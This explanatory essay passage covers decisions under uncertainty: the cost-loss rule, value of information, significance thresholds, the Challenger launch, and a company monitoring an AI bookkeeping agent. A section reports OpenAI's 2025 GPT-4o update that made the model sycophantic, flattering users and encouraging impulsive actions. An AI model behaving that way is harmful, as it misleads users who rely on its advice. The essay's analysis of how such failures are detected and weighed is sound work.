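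Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that health scientists need evidence of both correlation and mechanism. Williamson qualifies this in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, saying that to establish a cause, one "normally" has to establish both a correlation and a mechanism that can account for it. Correlation alone isn't enough because it has many other possible explanations. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* lists confounding, biased selection, chance and "fishing" (searching the data until something turns up).

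Bradford Hill's own work supports combining counts with knowledge of the mechanism. He led the first randomised trial of the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis, which had positive results. According to *Protocol*, he still didn't consider the drug's effectiveness established, because evidence about how bacteria become resistant counted against it.

One objection to using mechanisms as evidence is that the body is too complicated. In cystic fibrosis, the more researchers learned about the underlying processes, the harder it became to predict from them whether a treatment would work. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* replies that this objection defeats only reasoning from mechanisms alone, and that evidence of a mechanism can still count when a comparative study supports it. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, finds the original thesis ambiguous about what kind of evidence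 it requires and how much. She accepts two weaker versions and rejects the stronger ones.

The philosopher Bennett Holman disputes the lesson that Howick draws from CAST. In his account, which Leefmann summarises, experts had long disagreed about the mechanism. Even Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the theory that extra beats lead to sudden death, wanted to suppress them in only a minority of patients. Drug companies supported the organiser of a conference that accepted fewer extra beats as sufficient proof of benefit, and then promoted the theory to doctors. On this view, CAST shows how commercial interests can make a disputed mechanism look certain, but that is still a weakness of mechanistic evidence. An agent's developer who would rather blame the bank's file than the agent has a similar interest.

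Trial results can also mislead when people apply them too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended CAST's findings from patients who had had heart attacks to people with quite different heart conditions. To judge whether a result carries over, people need some idea of why it occurred. Likewise, a company needs some idea of why an agent failed in replays of last year's closes to judge whether the failure will recur next year.

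*The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions* describes a proposed reform called EBM+, which treats studies of mechanisms on a par with studies of association. Greenhalgh (2026), in *Adding a ‘+’ to ‘EBM’ Is Insufficient and Misleading*, considers the reform a step in the right direction but inadequate. She argues that people pushed mechanistic studies aside because they read a 1979 ranking of evidence too rigidly.

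Neither camp would accept that a plausible mechanism plus a fall from 11 passes to 9 establishes a cause. Howick would want a proper comparison, and Russo and Williamson's thesis requires a correlation, which two such counts can't establish. But the company can run the same month repeatedly from an identical starting point, with and without the change, whereas a doctor can treat a patient's heart attack only once. If the closes fail with the new bank file and pass with the old one, and the traces show refunds disappearing at the import step, the company has evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism.

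## When to act before the statistics are conclusive

The company has to choose a response by the next close, even if it hasn't finished its replays. The choice depends on how likely it is that the agent has got worse, what each response would cost and how much damage it would prevent, so a 19% chance of a decline can justify one response but be far too low to justify another.

### The cost-loss rule

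Suppose a response costs C and would prevent a loss L if the decline is real. Let P be the probability of a decline. A company that acts pays C whatever the truth is. A company that does nothing loses L with probability P, so its expected loss is P × L. Acting is cheaper on average when C is less than P × L, which means:

P > C/L

After nine passes in twelve closes, P was 19% when the company had only a vague suspicion, and 82% when it already knew the agent misread the bank's new file. Suppose a real decline would cost the company $48,000 in corrections and penalties over the next year. Having an accountant review every close would cost a tenth of that, and a new agent would cost half.

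| Response | Cost | Probability needed | Expected saving at 19% | Expected saving at 82% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every close | $4,800 | 10% | $9,120 | $39,360 |
| New agent | $24,000 | 50% | $9,120 | $39,360 |

The review is justified with or without the known mechanism, but the new agent is justified only with it. Both probabilities assume a well-measured baseline of 92%. If the baseline comes only from year one's twelve closes, they fall to 9% without the mechanism and 65% with it. The review then just misses its threshold when the mechanism is unknown, but the new agent's result doesn't change.

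L has to be the loss that the response would prevent. If the accountant would catch only 60% of the damage, the threshold for the review rises from 10% to 17%. The rule also compares each response only with doing nothing. At a probability of 82%, the review plus the damage it missed would cost about $20,500 on average, less than the new agent would cost. Repairing the import step would cost only $2,000, and a new agent might misread the bank's file too.

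### What one more close is worth

The company could also wait for more results, but waiting helps only if a new result could change the decision, and one more close usually can't. A failure triples the odds of a decline, and a pass multiplies them by 9/11. The 19% would therefore rise to 41% after a failure or fall to 16% after a pass, both too low to justify a new agent. The 82% would rise to 93% or fall to 78%, both high enough. It would take two failures in a row to raise the 19% above 50%, and eight passes in a row to bring the 82% below it.

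Waiting is more useful when the probability is near the threshold. At 50%, buying the new agent and doing nothing both have an expected cost of $24,000. If the company waits a month and buys only after a failure, the expected cost falls to $22,500, including the damage from a real decline in the meantime. The saving is small because the next close has only a one in six chance of failing.

Replays provide results sooner. If there were an 82% chance that the agent had got worse, the company would buy the new agent for $24,000. A perfect test would let it buy only in those 82% of cases, reducing the average cost to $19,680, so the test would be worth $4,320. The same calculation gives $4,560 at 19%. No real test is worth more than a perfect one, but eight replays at $50 each, or $400 in total, would be good value even if they only partly settled the question.

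Economists use the term "value of information" for this saving. *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, from the University of York, describes how researchers there applied the idea to medicine, including the choice of which treatments to study next.

The cost-loss rule also doesn't account for whether the company can reverse its decision. The company can stop a monthly review after spending $400, but it can't get back the price of a new agent. When two responses look about equally good, the one that is easier to undo is better because the company can still use what it learns later. The agent's actions also differ in how easily they can be undone. An accountant can correct a wrong ledger entry next month, but the company may not be able to recover a payment to the wrong supplier. The company might therefore require a much lower probability of a problem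 to stop the agent from sending payments than to stop it from drafting the accounts.

Ranked from the mildest to the most drastic, the company's options might look like this.

| Response | Assumed cost | What the company learns | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | $200 | Where the failures began | Nothing to undo |
| Replay failed closes with and without a suspected change | $400 | Whether the change causes failures | Nothing to undo |
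| Have an accountant review each close | $400 a month | Errors that the usual checker misses | Stop the reviews |
| Run an older version or a person in parallel | $800 a month | How both perform on the same books | Stop the second run |
| Repair one step or restore an earlier version | $2,000 | Whether the failures stop | Restore the current version and its notes |
| Buy a new agent | $24,000 | Little until it has its own record | Slow and expensive |
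| Withdraw the agent and close the books by hand | $36,000 | Nothing more about the agent | Reinstate it and test it again |

Reading the logs and replaying past closes provide only information. The accountant's review and the parallel run also protect against losses, so with either in place, the company can keep collecting one result a month at much less risk.

### The case against significance thresholds

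The two years' counts have a one-sided p-value of 0.30. A company that acts only on statistically significant results would do nothing at either 19% or 82%.

In *The irrelevance of inference* (1999), Claxton argued against this practice in medicine. He held that a health service should choose the treatment with the best expected results for its cost, whether or not the difference is significant. Uncertainty matters for the separate decision of whether to pay for more research. The argument still divides people, and Gabrio calls the paper "notorious" in *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* The economist Charles Manski similarly objects in *Treatment Choice With Trial Data* (2019) that the foundations of hypothesis tests are distant from the problem of choosing a treatment. He recommends Abraham Wald's decision theory instead.

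In the bookkeeping example, requiring a significant result before switching agents can lead to many more wrong choices. Suppose the company must choose between its present agent and a new version that costs nothing extra. One has a true success rate of 92% and the other 75%, and the company tests each on twelve closes. If it picks the one with more passes and breaks ties with a coin toss, it chooses correctly 86% of the time. If it switches only after a significant result on Fisher's one-sided test, it adopts a better new version just 15% of the time. It almost never adopts a worse one, so if either version is equally likely to be better, it chooses correctly about 57% of the time. *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs* similarly reports that, for the designs of real trials, choosing the treatment with the better average result came much closer to the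 best possible choice than rules based on hypothesis tests did.

In *Treatment with Data from Statistically Imprecise Trials*, Manski (2025) compares the Bayesian approach with two criteria that don't need a prior, maximin and minimax regret. Maximin picks the action with the best worst case. The company would therefore buy the new agent however unlikely a decline was, because the worst case would cost $24,000 instead of $48,000. Minimax regret picks the action with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best available action. Doing nothing could cost $43,200 more than the review, while an unnecessary review would waste $4,800, so this criterion favours the review. It gives no reason to prefer buying or not buying the new agent, because either mistake would cost $24,000.

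Thresholds have serious defenders. A scientist who publishes a finding can't know every decision that readers will base on it, so no single cost/loss ratio (C/L) applies. Kyburg notes in *Decisions, Conclusions, and Utilities* that the founders of both main schools of statistics saw their theories as theories of rational behaviour. Ronald Fisher was the great exception, and he dismissed subjective beliefs as irrelevant to science.

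The practical argument for thresholds is that they guard against self-deception. The cost-loss rule needs a prior, and the person who sets it may want a particular answer. A manager who dislikes the agent can present a hunch as a mechanism and move the estimate from 19% to 82% without any new evidence. A threshold based on the data alone is harder to manipulate. It also limits how often a company intervenes. With twenty task types and a 10% threshold, the company might review several healthy agents at once, and its staff might stop taking the reviews seriously.

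The company can get most of this protection by writing down its priors and costs before it sees the results. Those figures determine how strong the evidence has to be. With a 5% prior, the review needs a likelihood ratio of at least 2.1 and the new agent needs 19. With a 50% prior, the review is worth having before the first close. The company would still choose a threshold in advance, but unlike the conventional 5%, it would reflect the company's costs. *The analogy between decision and inference* makes the related criticism that "accepting" a hypothesis leaves out the profits and costs of any real decision.

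### Making things worse by correcting them

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming used a funnel to show why constant intervention can do harm. Someone drops marbles through a funnel aimed at a target, and each marble lands a random distance away. In one version, the person moves the funnel after every drop to compensate for the last miss, so if a marble lands 3 cm to the right, they move the funnel 3 cm to the left.

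If the first marble's random error is e₁ and the second's is e₂, the correction moves the funnel by −e₁ and the second marble lands at e₂ − e₁. The two errors are independent, so their variances add. The variance of the landing position is therefore twice what it would be if nobody touched the funnel, and the standard deviation is 41% higher.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent's estimate of unpaid bills has a random error of about $1,000 each month. If the company subtracts last month's error from this month's estimate, the typical error grows to about $1,400. This correction multiplies the error variance by 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between successive errors, so it helps only when errors persist enough for r to be above 0.5. Pass-or-fail results don't follow this formula, but rewriting the agent's instructions after every failure carries a similar risk. Each rewrite can introduce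 new faults, and the company never gets a long record of any one version.

An automatic response can be even more harmful. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a betting monitor on a program that corrects an AI model's forecasts as new data arrive. This kind of monitor limits false alarms however often someone checks it. An alarm made the program adapt faster and partly reset its estimate of its own uncertainty.

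On artificial scores in random order, the monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On five real data streams, including weather and road traffic, it raised one in all 135 runs, although its guarantee allows only about 7. The guarantee assumes that the order of the scores carries no information. When Han and Qu ran the full program on artificial data with no drift, all 60 runs raised alarms, so the program's own scores were enough to violate the assumption.

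On the weather data, the alarms came every 5 to 10 steps during a stretch of large errors and kept the response switched on. With one forecasting model, the worst squared error was 12 times as large as without the monitor. With the other two, errors grew past the study's limit in all six runs. The partial reset alone reproduced this failure, while faster adaptation alone did not. The system's useful part was a simple limit on how much one unusual observation could change the program, and that limit needs no statistical guarantee. Han and Qu conclude that such monitors lack a response that does limited harm when an alarm is wrong.

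### The Challenger launch

NASA planned to launch the space shuttle Challenger on the morning of 28 January 1986, when the temperature was forecast to be about 26°F (−3°C). Its booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber seals called O-rings in the joints between them. The evening before the planned launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

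The engineers could explain how cold could cause a leak. Pressure at ignition opens the joints slightly, and the seals have to fill the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiffer and fills it more slowly, so hot gas can escape. When the plates around a compressed seal moved apart in a bench test, the seal kept contact at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and lost it for more than ten minutes at 50°F.

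The flight record seemed less clear. The 53°F flight had left thick black soot behind a seal, but gas had also got past a seal at 75°F. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the engineer Roger Boisjoly said he couldn't quantify his concern when asked. NASA officials objected to the advice, and Thiokol's managers reversed it after a private discussion of about half an hour. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, later explained, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Demanding that proof amounts to setting C/L close to 1, as if a delay were as bad as losing the shuttle.

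The managers had compared temperatures only among flights with damaged seals, and they saw no pattern. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights. Seals were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. Fisher's one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.003, but this exaggerates the evidence because the Commission chose the dividing line after the accident. A passage printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986) divides the flights by air temperature at 61°F, which gives damage on 3 of 3 colder flights and 4 of 21 warmer ones, with a p-value of 0.017. The evidence looked weak the night before the Challenger launch partly because nobody at NASA or Thiokol had compared the damaged and undamaged flights.

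In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, whose work inspired the case study in *Examples and applications*, used data from 23 earlier launches to estimate the risk of a catastrophic joint failure. They fitted a curve relating seal damage to temperature and combined it with the chance that damage would lead to disaster. The estimated risk was at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. By these figures, waiting for warmer weather was worthwhile if it cost less than 11% of the loss from a failure. The estimate for 31°F is uncertain because that temperature is 22 degrees below the coldest seal temperature in the data.

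Hindsight makes the engineers' case look stronger than it was that night. Even Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, who opposed the launch, told the Rogers Commission that much of the temperature data was inconclusive. Seals had also held in four ground tests between 47°F and 50°F. If the true risk was 13%, the launch would probably have succeeded, and people might have remembered the warning as a false alarm. A fair assessment of such warnings would also count those that came before uneventful launches. The engineers' defenders reply that the engineers had tried to get the launch temperatures but lacked many of them.

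The engineers didn't need a strong case for delaying the launch, because a short delay would have done little harm compared with the loss of a shuttle and its crew. A permanent limit of 53°F would have been more disruptive, and one NASA manager reportedly complained that it could prevent launches until April. But the managers could have postponed one launch without accepting a permanent limit. NASA was unlikely to weigh the risks this way, because it had resisted probabilistic risk analysis. Its former head of reliability said, "Statistics don't count for anything," according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

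### The sycophancy release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to release the update.

OpenAI's standard tests of the update generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable results and released the update, which it later said was "the wrong call".

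OpenAI could have identified a possible cause beforehand. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but nobody seems to have connected it with the testers' unease. The A/B test couldn't resolve the doubt because it relied on the same kind of user approval that may have caused the problem.

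Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling its testers on the basis of automated tests and A/B results. Interconnects is more sympathetic. It notes that OpenAI checks something like hundreds of signals before a release and that relying on qualitative judgements feels risky. With that many checks, some false alarms are almost certain, so a company that stopped for every doubt would release almost nothing.

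OpenAI describes its choice as releasing the update or withholding it, but it could also have delayed the release briefly to find out what felt wrong and test for it. A short delay would have done less harm than releasing a faulty model to ChatGPT's users. The company finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. Restoring it took only about a day, but OpenAI couldn't undo any harm to people who had acted on the model's advice. The company now says it will block releases on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good.

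### A procedure fixed in advance

The bookkeeping company can avoid arguing about the burden of proof after a bad month by settling its rules before the year begins. It should record its priors, its cost estimates and the name of the person who will decide. A possible set of rules, using the figures above, is:

| Trigger | Response | What ends or reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| A failed close, a change of model or file format, or a specific written concern | Read the logs and have a person regrade the close | The logs show no fault |
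| The CUSUM chart crosses its 1.80 line, or the logs suggest a mechanism | Run eight controlled replays | Results are similar with and without the suspected change |
| The probability of a decline rises above 17% | Have an accountant review every close | The probability falls below 10% |
| Replays confirm a mechanism | Repair the step or restore the earlier version | Complete closes still fail after the change |
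| The probability is above 50% and no repair has worked | Buy a new agent and run the old one in parallel for three months | The old agent does better on the same closes |
| A duplicate or unauthorised payment | Stop the agent from sending payments immediately | A new check blocks every test payment that it should |

The last trigger doesn't depend on a success rate, because a single wrong payment may be impossible to recover. For other problems, the company should make one change at a time so that it can tell which one worked. After a repair, it should restart the chart at zero, since the earlier results came from a different version of the agent.

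The threshold for starting a review is higher than the threshold for ending it, so that the review doesn't switch on and off with every result. From 19%, four passes in a row bring the probability just below 10% and end the review. With a single threshold of 17%, one pass would end the review and the next failure would restart it.
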